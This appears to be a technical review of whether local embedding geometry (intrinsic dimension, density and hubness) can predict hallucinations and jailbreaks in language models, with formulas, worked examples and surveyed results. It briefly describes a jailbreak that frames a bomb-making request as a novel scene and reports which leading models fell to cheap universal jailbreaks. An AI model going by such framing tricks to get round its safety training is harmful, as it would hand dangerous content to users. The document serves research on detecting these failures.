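# Local Embedding Geometry as a Predictor of Hallucinations and Jailbreaks in Language Models

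## What is being predicted, and what must geometry beat?

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, represents text as vectors, which are lists of often several thousand numbers. Each vector is a point in a space with as many dimensions as the list has numbers. Local embedding geometry measures how the other points around a given point are arranged. Its main statistics are local intrinsic dimension (roughly, the number of directions in which nearby points vary), density scores (how crowded the space around a point is) and hubness (the tendency of a few points to be near neighbours of very many others). Researchers first used these statistics to flag manipulated or unfamiliar inputs to image classifiers. Researchers have since studied whether they can also predict when a language model will give false answers (hallucinations) or replies that its safety training should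 have prevented (jailbreaks).

A model's own output probabilities already give a rough warning of error with almost no extra computation, so a geometric score is worth computing only if it adds something to that warning. To establish this, it is not enough to show that geometry differs, on average, between good and bad cases, or even that a geometric score picks out the bad cases in held-out data.

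### From tokens to probabilities

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each. It then passes the vectors through a series of layers, each of which computes a new vector for every token using the vectors of that token and the ones before it. The vector for a token at a given layer is called a hidden state, or activation. In Llama-2-7B, an open model that Meta released in 2023, each hidden state has 4,096 numbers.

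To predict the next token, the model takes the last token's hidden state from the final layer and multiplies it by a matrix of weights. This gives one score for every token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. After "The capital of France is", most of the probability should fall on "Paris". The program picks a token, often by sampling from these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats.

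*From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Pourreza and colleagues, 2026) treats this last step as ordinary classification. Each token in the vocabulary is a class with its own weight vector, and the model's top choice is the class with the highest score for the current hidden state. On this view, methods built for image classifiers can be applied to language models, though the number of classes grows from at most thousands to hundreds of thousands.

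### Three places to measure

Studies of "geometry" may measure quite different things. Some pass the whole prompt through a separate encoder, a model that turns a text into a single vector (an embedding), and look at where that vector falls among the embeddings of other prompts. This requires no access to the model under test and can be done before that model runs. But the embedding describes only the prompt, so it is the same whichever model answers.

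Other studies analyze each prompt on its own. They treat the vectors of all its tokens as a cloud of points and estimate how many directions the cloud varies in.

One can also compare the hidden state of the last token with the last-token hidden states of other prompts. These stored vectors form the reference set, which is searched for neighbours. Yin, Srinivasa and Chang (2024) use this method in *Characterizing Truthfulness in Large Language Model Generations with Local Intrinsic Dimension*. They choose the last token because each position draws only on earlier ones, so only the last can carry information from the whole text. They take its hidden state from a middle layer because they found that the final layer was not always the most informative. A common variant averages the hidden states over all the tokens of the answer.

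The dimension of the cloud of tokens within a prompt and the dimension around a last-token hidden state are different quantities, so a result for one does not support a claim about the other.

### Hallucinations and jailbreaks

A hallucination is a fluent answer that is false or unsupported. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) give an example in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. When asked what the cancer drug sotorasib targets, a model sometimes names the protein variant KRAS G12C, which is right, and sometimes KRAS G12D, which is wrong, even though the instructions are identical. They call such arbitrary errors confabulations and distinguish them from errors a model makes consistently, for instance because its training data contained a common misconception. Several of the detectors discussed below can catch only confabulations.

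Each study's labelling rule determines what counts as a hallucination. Yin and colleagues mark an answer as truthful if it scores at least 0.5 on ROUGE-L, which measures the word sequences it shares with a reference answer. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 16 detectors on 17 datasets, uses another language model to sort answers into correct, hallucinated and abstaining, then drops the abstentions. An overlap rule can reject a correct answer because it is wordy, so a detector tested under that rule may score higher by detecting wordiness.

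Current models still hallucinate. In November 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis, in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, reported hallucination rates of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum reasoning effort. The test has 3,000 open-answer questions, which models answer without tools, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*. The hallucination rate measures how often a model guessed when it did not have the right answer, so the share of false answers among all its answers is lower.

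A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model give output it was trained to refuse. A model that turns down a direct request for bomb-making instructions might supply them when the user asks for a scene in a novel where one character teaches another. Some writers use the word more broadly, for any technique that gets past a developer's safeguards, including the filters and monitors around the model. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research non-profit FAR.AI, uses this broader sense and reports tests on four leading models in July 2026. FAR.AI looked for "universal" jailbreaks, which work on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain such as biology or hacking. It found them for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at a cost of under $300 each. It found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one for either with the same toolkit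 would cost more than $14,000. Jailbreaks are therefore still a problem, but models differ widely in how well they resist them, and successful jailbreaks are rare on the best-defended models.

### Flagging, detecting and forecasting

"Predicting failure" can mean three tasks, and they differ in what the predictor has to go on.

One task is to flag out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, which are unlike those the model was trained on. A classifier trained only on cats and dogs will still answer "cat" or "dog" when shown a picture of a lorry, and Liu and colleagues compare this forced answer to a hallucination. The analogy is useful but loose, because a model can answer an unfamiliar question correctly and a familiar one wrongly. A method that detects OOD inputs well may therefore be poor at detecting errors.

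Another task is to detect a bad answer once the model has written it. The detector can then use the answer's wording, its probabilities and its hidden states. Most research on hallucination detection addresses this task.

Forecasting failure before the model answers is harder, because only the question is available. It would also be more useful, because a system could look something up, pass the question to a stronger model or decline, without first producing a false answer. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026), a benchmark of hallucinations in computer code, suggests that questions carry some signal. It tested 17 models on 270 prompts. Eleven prompts made every model hallucinate, and ten made none do so. Prompts about software packages that do not exist were among the most likely to cause hallucinations. Ten of the twelve prompts about npm, the JavaScript package registry, caused them in at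 least 16 models. The identity of the prompt explained 34% of the variance, so a forecast that used only the prompt and made the same prediction for every model could not account for more than about a third of the variation on this benchmark. Phrasing also mattered, with hallucination rates differing by 21 percentage points between prompts framed as documentation and prompts framed as questions.

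### The confidence scores

The simplest rival to geometry is perplexity, which measures how improbable the model found its own answer. For an answer y of T tokens to a prompt x, it is

PPL = exp( −(1/T) · Σ log p(yₜ | x, earlier tokens) )

A token's surprisal is the negative log of its probability, and perplexity is the exponential of the average surprisal. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8, the average surprisal is 0.34 and the perplexity is 1.41. A model that gave every token probability 1 would have a perplexity of 1. Perplexity requires only one answer and almost no extra computation.

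Predictive entropy looks at the spread of answers the model might have given. The space of possible answers is too large to sum over, so researchers sample N answers and average their negative log probabilities:

H ≈ −(1/N) · Σ log p(yᵢ | x)

Long answers get low probabilities because an answer's probability is the product of its token probabilities. A length-normalised version therefore divides each answer's log probability by its number of tokens.

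*Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) notes that token-level scores such as these two conflate uncertainty over meaning with uncertainty over phrasing. A model that divides its probability among "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris" looks uncertain even if it is certain of the fact. Semantic entropy, the method of Farquhar and colleagues, addresses this by sampling several answers (they use ten), grouping those that mean the same, and computing entropy over the groups. Two answers go in the same group if a second language model judges that each entails the other.

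*HalluScan* (2026) gives a version that needs only counts. With K answers, the probability of a group is the share of answers in it, and

H = −Σ pₖ log pₖ

Suppose a model answers the sotorasib question ten times. Seven answers name KRAS G12C in various wordings, two name KRAS G12D and one names some other protein. These three groups have shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, so the entropy is 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80. It would be 0 if all ten answers agreed, and 1.09 if the groups had four, three and three answers. If all ten answers were worded differently and were grouped by wording instead of meaning, the entropy would be 2.30, the maximum, even if they all meant the same thing.

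The grouping can go wrong. Farquhar and colleagues describe a question about the launch of a television service in which some answers gave the full date and others only the year. The method put them in separate groups and so indicated uncertainty when there was almost none. A more basic limit is that semantic entropy cannot detect errors that a model makes consistently, because ten identical wrong answers have an entropy of 0. This is one place where geometry could in principle help, if consistent errors leave some trace in the hidden states.

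To compute P(True), a researcher shows the model its answer, in some versions next to alternative answers it has produced, asks whether the answer is true, and records the probability of the token "True". A cruder, related method asks the model to state its confidence in words. This works even for commercial models that don't expose probabilities, but Li and colleagues found it generally weaker than comparing repeated answers.

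The trained probe is a different kind of baseline because it learns from labels. It is a small classifier that researchers train on the hidden states of answers already marked true or false. Yin and colleagues, for instance, trained theirs on 1,500 truthful and 1,500 untruthful examples from each dataset. The labels help when new questions resemble the training questions, but performance falls when they do not, as Farquhar and colleagues found when they tested their probe on other datasets. *Semantic Entropy Probes* instead trains a probe to predict semantic entropy from hidden states, so it does not need correctness labels.

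A probe is a particularly informative baseline for a geometric score because both can read the same hidden states. If the probe succeeds on new data where the geometric score fails, the hidden states contained the information but the score did not capture it. A geometric score that needs no labels might still be better when labels are scarce or the questions keep changing.

### What an AUROC does and does not measure

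Using any of the scores above to flag a case requires a threshold. To compare scores without choosing a threshold, researchers use the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen bad case a higher score than a randomly chosen good one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUROC of 1.

Suppose a detector gives two false answers scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three true answers scores of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. The false answer has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs of a false and a true answer, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

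The AUROC does not depend on how common bad cases are, because it compares one bad case with one good case. A detector that catches 90% of jailbreaks and wrongly flags 5% of harmless prompts has an AUROC of about 0.98, if both sets of scores follow bell curves of equal width. If 10 of 10,000 prompts are jailbreaks, this detector catches 9 of them but also flags about 500 harmless prompts, so fewer than 2% of its alarms are correct. If half the prompts were jailbreaks, it would raise 4,500 correct alarms and 250 false ones. The AUROC is therefore a fair guide to a detector's usefulness for hallucinations on hard questions, where errors are frequent, but it can greatly overstate usefulness for jailbreaks in ordinary traffic, where attacks are rare.

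The baselines that geometry must beat also vary in strength from study to study. Farquhar and colleagues found that semantic entropy did much better than the alternatives, with an average AUROC of 0.79 over 30 combinations of task and model, compared with 0.70 for P(True) and about 0.69 for both length-normalised entropy and their probe. Li and colleagues found nearly the reverse on question answering. Perplexity beat semantic entropy with all four of their main models, and a trained probe beat perplexity, though the probe had the advantage of training on the same datasets it was tested on. They sampled five answers where Farquhar and colleagues sampled ten, and used newer models and different datasets. Whether geometry "beats confidence" therefore depends a good deal on which confidence score a study uses and how well the study implements it.

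### The hypothesis behind the research

The reason to look at geometry is a guess about where failures happen. One version is that models fail where their training data were thin. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* describes confabulation in similar terms, as the result of answering a question beyond what the model effectively knows. If thin training data leave sparse or disordered regions among the hidden states, distances to neighbours might reveal them. Similarly, safety training covers some kinds of prompt, and a jailbreak may work by using a prompt of another kind.

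Yin and colleagues propose instead that failures happen where kinds of data mix. They suppose that truthful answers stay close to natural human language, which is highly structured and so varies in few directions. An untruthful continuation combines a human prompt with text from the model's own, more complicated distribution, and the mixture should have a higher local intrinsic dimension. But the model writes its correct answers too, so mixing alone cannot distinguish true answers from false ones. The hypothesis also requires that a model's correct text resemble human text more closely than its incorrect text does.

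The thin-data version is hard to test because people outside the developer usually cannot inspect a model's training data. Liu and colleagues note that even with access, the relevant statistics would be impractical to compute at that scale. Researchers have to substitute a reference set of a few hundred or a few thousand prompts, and a point far from those prompts may still be close to much of the training data. Popular misconceptions are an even harder case because training text repeats them often, so a model that reproduces one may be in a dense and well-ordered region. *An Information–Theoretic Model of Abduction for Detecting Hallucinations in Explanations* raises a related objection to statistical detectors in general: a model can produce a confident, low-entropy continuation that is invalid as an explanation. A jailbreak in everyday English also need not be unusual by any measure of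 distance.

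## How are local dimension, density and hubness computed?

Almost all of these statistics start with the distances from one vector to its k nearest neighbours in the reference set, written r₁ to rₖ in increasing order. The distance is usually Euclidean, or straight-line, distance. Density scores depend on how large these distances are, whereas local intrinsic dimension (LID) depends only on the ratios between them. Hubness depends on how often a point is among the nearest neighbours of other points.

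### Dimension as a growth rate

Doubling the radius of a circle multiplies its area by four, and doubling the radius of a ball multiplies its volume by eight. In m dimensions the volume grows as r to the power m. If points lie evenly through the space, the number of points inside the ball grows at the same rate. Suppose n points lie within a distance r of some centre and N points lie within a larger distance R. Then

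m = ln(N / n) / ln(R / r)

If 10 points lie within a distance of 1 and 80 within a distance of 2, m is ln 8 / ln 2 = 3. m would be the same if each point had 4,096 coordinates, because it depends on how many directions the points vary in. *Unsupervised Feature Selection Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) describes how widening the radius slightly brings in few new points where the dimension is low and many where it is high. A 10% wider radius takes in 21% more points in two dimensions and about 570% more in twenty.

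The computer scientist Michael Houle turned this count into a definition by letting the step shrink to nothing. Let F(r) be the probability that a random data point lies within a distance r of the point x, and F′(r) the rate at which that probability rises. The definition, which Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, apply to image classifiers, is

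LID(r) = r · F′(r) / F(r)

This is the percentage growth in F for each 1% growth in r. The LID of x is the limit of LID(r) as r goes to zero. If the points are spread evenly over an m-dimensional surface, F(r) is c·r^m for some constant c, and the formula gives r · c·m·r^(m−1) / (c·r^m) = m. The constant c, which depends on the density, cancels out.

LID depends on how distances from a point are distributed, so when the points are spread unevenly, it need not equal the dimension of the surface or even be a whole number. For example, if the density of points on a flat sheet falls off as 1/r, where r is the distance from x, the number of points within r grows in proportion to r rather than r². The LID at x is then 1, although the sheet has two dimensions.

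### Estimating LID from a few distances

In practice there are only k distances to work with. The usual estimator assumes that F(r) = (r/w)^m inside a ball of radius w, and picks the m that makes the observed distances most probable. Under that assumption the log-likelihood of the k distances is

k·ln m + (m − 1)·Σ ln rᵢ − k·m·ln w

Setting its derivative with respect to m to zero gives k/m = Σ ln(w/rᵢ). Using the distance to the k-th neighbour as w, this becomes the maximum-likelihood estimate:

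LID = 1 / [ (1/k) · Σ ln(rₖ / rᵢ) ]

Levina and Bickel (2004), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Intrinsic Dimension*, derived an estimator of this kind by treating the neighbours as a Poisson process, meaning points that fall at random with a fixed average density. Ma and colleagues average over all k neighbours, as in the formula above. Yin and colleagues average over k − 1, as does *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Earth Representations* (2025), because the term for the k-th neighbour is always ln 1 = 0. Averaging over k makes every estimate larger by a factor of k/(k − 1), which is an increase of 5% at k = 20 and 0.2% at k = 500. Because this factor is the same for every point, it doesn't change their ranking by LID or the AUROC.

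The method of moments is simpler. Under the same assumption, the average distance to a neighbour should be w·m/(m + 1). Replacing this with the observed mean distance r̄ and solving for m gives

LID = r̄ / (rₖ − r̄)

Huang, Campello and colleagues (2024), in *LDReg*, chose this version for its simplicity when they needed to compute LID repeatedly while training a network.

### A worked example

Suppose points A and B each have four neighbours, and the fourth is at a distance of 1.0 in both cases.

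| Point | Distances to neighbours | Maximum likelihood, averaged over 4 | Maximum likelihood, averaged over 3 | Method of moments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5, 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 | 3.5 | 2.6 | 3.4 |
| B | 0.90, 0.95, 0.98, 1.0 | 22.6 | 17.0 | 22.5 |

For A, the logarithms of 1.0/0.5, 1.0/0.7, 1.0/0.9 and 1.0/1.0 are 0.693, 0.357, 0.105 and 0. They add up to 1.155 and average 0.289, so the LID is 1/0.289, or about 3.5. For B, the logarithms add up to only 0.177, which gives an LID of 22.6. The method of moments replaces the logarithms with the mean distance. A's mean is 0.775, so its LID is 0.775/(1.0 − 0.775), or about 3.4.

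B scores so much higher because nearly all the volume of a high-dimensional ball lies close to its surface. The outer tenth of the radius contains 27% of the volume in three dimensions and 88% in twenty. A point in a high-dimensional cloud should therefore have almost no close neighbours and many farther away at nearly the same distance, as B does.

The formula ignores direction, however, so the same distances would give B an estimate of 22.6 even if its four neighbours were bunched together on one straight line, some way off to one side. A high LID estimate can therefore come from neighbours that spread out in many directions or from a point that stands apart from its nearest cluster. If false answers have higher LID than true ones, researchers should check whether they are simply further from the reference set, because a plain distance score would then work as well.

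Ma and colleagues give an example in which LID distinguishes two points that have the same density scores. Each point has 50 neighbours nearby, with the same mean distance (0.19) and the same kernel density (0.92), but their estimated LIDs are 1.53 and 4.36.

### TwoNN and the dimension of a whole dataset

Intrinsic dimension (ID) can also describe a whole dataset. Facco, d'Errico and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information*, estimate it using only each point's two nearest neighbours. Their estimator, TwoNN, computes the ratio μ = r₂/r₁ for every point. If the density is constant out to the second neighbour and the data have dimension d, the share of ratios no larger than μ should be

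F(μ) = 1 − μ^(−d)

Density does not affect the ratio of the two neighbour distances, because both distances grow by the same factor when the data are sparser. Half of the ratios should exceed 1.41 in two dimensions, but only 1.035 in twenty.

Rearranging the formula gives −ln(1 − F) = d · ln μ, a straight line with slope d. The program sorts the ratios and uses each one's rank, divided by the number of points, as its value of F. It then fits a line through the origin to −ln(1 − F) against ln μ. A few extreme ratios can greatly change the slope. On 2,500 points from a 20-dimensional distribution with many outliers, Facco and colleagues got an estimate of 6.05. After they dropped the largest 10% of the ratios, the estimate was 22.16. Dropping them barely changed the estimate for a 14-dimensional cube, so they made this step standard.

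A single ratio is too noisy to estimate the dimension at one point, so TwoNN pools the ratios from many points. It therefore cannot pick out one suspicious prompt from a set of prompts, but it can be applied to a single prompt by treating that prompt's tokens as the dataset. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models* (Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues, 2025) does this with GRIDE, a generalization of TwoNN that uses ratios of distances to farther neighbours, such as the fourth and the second.

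### Density scores

The simplest density score is rₖ, the distance to the k-th neighbour, which is larger in sparser neighbourhoods. A common variant is the mean distance to the k nearest neighbours. A and B above have the same fourth-neighbour distance, but their mean distances are 0.775 and 0.958, so the choice of score can matter.

Kernel density adds up a contribution from each of the n reference points, and the contribution shrinks smoothly with distance:

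KD(x) = (1/n) · Σ exp( −‖x − xᵢ‖² / 2h² )

Here ‖x − xᵢ‖ is the distance from x to a reference point, and h, the bandwidth, sets how quickly the point's contribution fades with distance. If we count only the four neighbours in the example, a bandwidth of 0.5 gives A a density of 0.33 and B a density of 0.16. A bandwidth of 5 nearly removes the difference, giving 0.99 and 0.98. A poor choice of bandwidth can therefore make the score useless, even where a better choice would make it informative.

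Mahalanobis distance does not use neighbours at all. It measures how far x is from the mean μ of the reference set, relative to how much the set varies in that direction:

D(x) = √[ (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ) ]

In this formula, Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together. Suppose the reference points have a standard deviation of 2 horizontally and 0.5 vertically, with no correlation. A point 2 units to the right of the mean has a Mahalanobis distance of 1, while a point 2 units above the mean has a distance of 4.

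This works well if the reference set forms a single oval cloud. If the points form a ring, the empty centre gets a distance of 0, as if it were the most typical place. Hidden states also pose a practical difficulty, because a covariance matrix for vectors of 4,096 numbers has no inverse unless there are more than 4,096 reference vectors, and many studies have fewer. Researchers then have to reduce the vectors to fewer dimensions or add a small constant to the diagonal of the matrix, and the scores depend on how they do it.

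The difference between LID and density is clearest when the scale changes. If every distance in the example becomes ten times as large, A's neighbours are at 5, 7, 9 and 10. The fourth-neighbour distance rises from 1 to 10, and kernel density at a fixed bandwidth falls almost to zero. The ratios stay the same, so A's LID is still 3.5. Ong, Bobrowski and colleagues (2026), in *A Universal Nearest-Neighbor Estimator for Intrinsic Dimensionality*, treat this scale invariance as a key requirement for any estimator of dimension. It helps when comparing layers whose hidden states differ in length, because their raw distances are not comparable. However, it also means that LID discards any information in the size of the distances. Mahalanobis distance is an exception among density scores. If the reference set is rescaled too, the covariance grows to match and the score does not change.

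### Hubness

The k-occurrence of a point x, written Nₖ(x), is the number of other points that have x among their k nearest neighbours. The average is always k, because every point has k neighbours to hand out. Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2010), in *Hubs in Space*, describe hubness through the distribution of these counts. The usual summary is its skewness:

skewness = (1/n) · Σ [ (Nₖ(xᵢ) − mean) / standard deviation ]³

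Skewness is 0 if the distribution is symmetric and positive if a few points have very high counts.

In a small example with k = 1, five points lie on a plane, one at the centre (0, 0) and the others at (0.9, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). All four outer points have the centre as their nearest neighbour, because they are further from each other than from it. The centre's own nearest neighbour is (0.9, 0). The counts are therefore 4, 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 1, a standard deviation of 1.55 and a skewness of about 1.3. The centre is a hub, and the three points with a count of 0 are called anti-hubs.

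In a high-dimensional space, a point can be the nearest neighbour of many more others. The maximum is two on a line, six in a plane, twelve in three dimensions and 196,560 in 24 dimensions. Distances also become more alike as the dimension rises. *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs* (Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni, 2025) illustrates this with 10,000 distances between random points. In 300 dimensions, none is below 20 and most are around 25. Nearly all the points then lie close to the surface of a sphere, and a point slightly nearer the centre is slightly nearer to all the others. That small difference is enough to make it the nearest neighbour of many points, though it is not close to any of them. *Nearest neighbors in high-dimensional data* (2009) concludes that hubs are an inherent property of high-dimensional space.

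Nielsen and colleagues call hubs that arise only in this way "nuisance hubs", and generally found them when comparing language models' hidden states by Euclidean distance. They found a different kind in next-token prediction, where they treated the tokens to which a model gave the highest probability as a text's nearest neighbours. Skewness exceeded 40 for all five models they tested, but the hubs were common tokens such as "the", "and" and the line break, which are often reasonable predictions. A high hubness score can therefore reflect token frequency as well as the geometry of the space.

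Hubs also affect the other statistics. If a few reference vectors appear in most lists of neighbours, many LID and density scores depend on those vectors, and an odd vector among them distorts all of those scores. Nielsen and colleagues recommend correcting for hubness before comparing hidden states by distance.

### Noise, locality and uneven density

The four neighbours in the worked example are far too few for a real estimate. Huang and colleagues derive how much information each distance gives about the dimension. It follows that an unbiased estimate from k independent distances has a standard error of at least m/√k, where m is the true dimension. That is 50% of the true dimension with four neighbours, 22% with 20 and 10% with 100. The error grows in proportion to the dimension, so a difference between estimates of 20 and 22 is much weaker evidence than one between 2 and 4. Huang and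 colleagues therefore argue for comparing LIDs on a logarithmic scale and averaging them with the geometric mean. Taking logarithms keeps the scores in the same order, so the AUROC doesn't change, but it can change a comparison of group averages.

Using more neighbours makes the estimate less noisy but includes data further from the point. Péter, Bailey and colleagues (2026) illustrate this problem with a lollipop-shaped dataset in *On the Use of Bagging for Local Intrinsic Dimensionality Estimation*. Around a point in the round part, the number of neighbours at first grows as the square of the radius, as expected in two dimensions. Once the radius reaches the stick, the growth becomes linear, and an estimate from that many neighbours combines data from both parts.

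Neighbourhoods are hard to keep local in high dimensions. If points are spread evenly through a ball, the 1% nearest its centre lie within 10% of the radius in two dimensions, 63% in ten and 79% in twenty. Yin and colleagues used 500 neighbours from sets of 2,000 answers. That is a quarter of the set, which in a ten-dimensional ball would extend to 87% of the radius. Their "local" dimension therefore describes much of the dataset as seen from one point. They report that detection of false answers kept improving as the number of neighbours approached the size of the whole set, which suggests that whatever their score picks up is not very local.

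Péter and colleagues try to reduce the noise in LID estimates without using more distant neighbours. They test two methods, bagging and smoothing. Bagging draws ten random subsets of the data, estimates LID in each and averages the results. Smoothing averages each point's estimate with those of its neighbours. On 19 synthetic datasets with known dimensions, each method reduced the mean squared error in almost every case, and combining them reduced it further. However, they chose the best settings for each dataset by comparing the estimates with the true dimension, which is unknown for a language model's hidden states. They leave tests on real data to future work.

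Noise also inflates dimension estimates made from very small neighbourhoods. Facco and colleagues placed 50,000 points on a flat plane and added slight noise in 20 other directions. With subsets of about 1,000 points, TwoNN correctly gave 2. With more points, the nearest neighbours were close enough for the noise to matter, and the estimate rose. They suggest repeating the estimate at several sample sizes and looking for a range over which it stays constant. Ong and colleagues found a similar effect on a six-dimensional sphere. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 raised the TwoNN estimate from 5.85 to 8.58 but left the maximum likelihood estimate almost unchanged, at 5.92. With ten times as much noise, both were far too high, at 10.23 and 8.04 respectively.

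All these estimators also assume that the density is roughly constant across the neighbourhood. Viswanathan and colleagues tested this for the tokens within a prompt and found that it held for up to about 20 neighbours. Yin and colleagues think it is unlikely to hold for their data, so they also use GeoMLE, a corrected version of maximum likelihood. GeoMLE estimates the dimension at several neighbourhood sizes on resampled copies of the data, fits a curve to the estimates as a function of radius, and extends the curve to a radius of zero.

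### A check on synthetic data

Before applying these methods to language models, Yin and colleagues tested them on synthetic data whose intrinsic dimension they knew. Each test used 1,000 points in a 4,096-dimensional space.

| Synthetic data | True dimension | Maximum likelihood | GeoMLE | TwoNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sphere | 10 | 8.63 | 8.65 | 8.78 |
| Sphere with noise | 10 | 11.45 | 9.64 | 13.97 |
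| Normal distribution | 20 | 15.54 | 20.33 | 17.54 |
| Normal distribution with noise | 20 | 15.72 | 22.36 | 17.81 |

Plain maximum likelihood underestimated the dimension by 14% when the true value was 10 and by 22% when it was 20. Ong and colleagues found that both maximum likelihood and TwoNN also underestimated the dimension of spheres with 10 to 40 dimensions, by a margin that grew with the dimension. One likely reason is that large neighbourhoods reach the edge of the cloud, beyond which there are no more points to count. On a standard set of 24 synthetic shapes, increasing the number of points from 625 to 5,000 reduced the average error from 22% to 12% for maximum likelihood and from 14% to 10% for TwoNN.

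Yin and colleagues argue that such errors matter little for detecting false answers, because a detector only has to rank answers by LID. This holds if the error is similar for true and false answers. Underestimation that grows with dimension shrinks the gaps between LIDs (a true gap of 10 became 6.9 in their test) but keeps their order. However, the error also depends on noise and on how evenly the points are spread. If false answers lie in noisier or more uneven regions than true ones, the estimated LIDs of the two groups could differ even when the underlying dimensions are the same. A detector could still use that difference, but it would not show that false answers vary in more directions.

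### Layer, position and reference set

The same answer has a different LID at each layer. In Llama-2-7B, Yin and colleagues found that average LID rises from the early layers to the middle ones and then falls. Detection performance followed a similar curve one or two layers later, so they chose the layer just after the one with the highest total LID. This rule requires no labels, unlike picking the layer that works best on the test data.

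The position of the token matters about as much. When Yin and colleagues gave the model the correct answer to a question about who starred in the Flint films (James Coburn), the LIDs at the answer's three tokens were 7.88, 9.96 and 4.79. Using the last token would therefore give quite a different result from averaging over the answer.

Estimates also depend on the size of the reference set. When Yin and colleagues varied the number of neighbours and the size of the set, the average LID ranged from about 6 to 30. With the number of neighbours fixed, larger sets gave lower estimates, whereas on Facco and colleagues' noisy plane they gave higher ones. An LID value therefore means little without the layer, the token position, the number of neighbours and the size of the reference set. The contents of the set seem to matter less, at least among question-answering datasets, since taking neighbours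 from a different dataset usually lowered detection performance only slightly.

A program must not count a point as its own neighbour, as Péter and colleagues point out. An exact copy of the prompt in the reference set causes the same problem because its distance from the prompt is 0, which makes the logarithm of rₖ/0 infinite and the estimated LID 0.

The largest differences come from what the points represent. Viswanathan and colleagues report dimensions of around 10 for the cloud of tokens within one prompt, compared with around 40 for last-token hidden states across many prompts. Shuffling a prompt's words raised the dimension of its token cloud, whereas earlier work on last tokens found that shuffled prompts had a lower dimension than normal ones. A reliable estimate for a token cloud also requires a prompt of about 500 tokens or more, and many questions to a chatbot are much shorter.

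## Do these statistics flag adversarial and unfamiliar inputs to classifiers?

Researchers first tested these statistics on image classifiers, which are especially likely to make mistakes on two kinds of input. An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the classifier mislabels it. An unfamiliar, or out-of-distribution, image shows something outside the classes the classifier has learned. Researchers adopted LID mainly to detect adversarial examples and density scores mainly to detect unfamiliar images.

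### Why an attacked image should have a high LID

CIFAR-10 is a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, each stored as 3,072 numbers. Almost all combinations of those numbers look like static. Ma and colleagues therefore think of natural images as lying on curved surfaces with far fewer dimensions than the space around them. The LID of a normal image should roughly equal the dimension of its surface.

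An attack can change all 3,072 numbers, and nothing keeps the change along the surface, so the altered image usually ends up slightly off it. Some of its neighbours still belong to the original surface because the image has barely moved. If nearly all of them did, the classifier would probably still get the image right, so the neighbours should come from several surfaces and together span more directions than those of a normal image. In the example above of two points with equal density, the LID was 1.53 for the normal point and 4.36 for the adversarial one.

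This argument is informal. Weerasinghe, Alpcan and colleagues (2021), in *Local Intrinsic Dimensionality Signals Adversarial Perturbations*, looked for a mathematical justification. They consider a normal point a, the point b to which an attack moves it, and a second normal point c. Let s be the distance from b to a, which is the size of the perturbation, and let y be the distance from b to c. F(r) is the share of the data within a distance r of b. If y is larger than s and there are enough data, then for a small positive number η

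ln[F(y)/F(s)] / ln(y/s + η) ≤ LID(b) ≤ ln[F(y)/F(s)] / ln(y/s − η)

As η shrinks, both bounds approach ln[F(y)/F(s)] / ln(y/s). This is the growth-rate formula of the previous section, with a and c marking the two radii. The example there had 10 points within a radius of 1 and 80 within a radius of 2, which gave a dimension of 3. If a larger perturbation puts a at a distance of 1.8 from b and c at 2.2, with the same numbers of points inside, the LID is ln 8 / ln 1.22, or about 10.4. From a point far enough away, all the data are at nearly the same distance, so the formula gives a high dimension.

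In tests on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10, the estimated LID and both bounds rose with the perturbation, but the bounds don't prove that LID must rise, because F(s) may grow too and cancel the effect. Weerasinghe and colleagues used perturbations of up to 2.5 times the distance between a and c, and acknowledge that real attacks tend to limit the change to avoid detection. The bounds were numerically unstable for very small perturbations, so the theory is least helpful for attacks that are hard to see. It also gives no reason to prefer LID to a plain distance score.

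### The LID detector

Ma and colleagues built their detector on an image classifier they had already trained. They took normal images in batches of 100 and made two altered copies of each, one with an attack and one with random noise of the same size. At every layer, they estimated each image's LID from its nearest neighbours among the 100 normal images (20 neighbours for MNIST and CIFAR-10, 30 for SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers). This gave one number per layer, or 26 for the CIFAR-10 network. They then trained a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of its inputs into a probability, to separate the attacked images from the normal and noisy ones.

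The noisy copies are a useful control, because a detector that reacted to any disturbance would flag them too. But the neighbourhoods were not very local, since 20 neighbours are a fifth of the batch.

They tested five attacks on each dataset and compared LID with kernel density. The AUROCs were as follows.

| Attack | MNIST, density | MNIST, LID | CIFAR-10, density | CIFAR-10, LID | SVHN, density | SVHN, LID |
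|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single step | 0.781 | 0.969 | 0.649 | 0.824 | 0.704 | 0.976 |
| Repeated steps until the first error | 0.981 | 0.996 | 0.684 | 0.825 | 0.772 | 0.876 |
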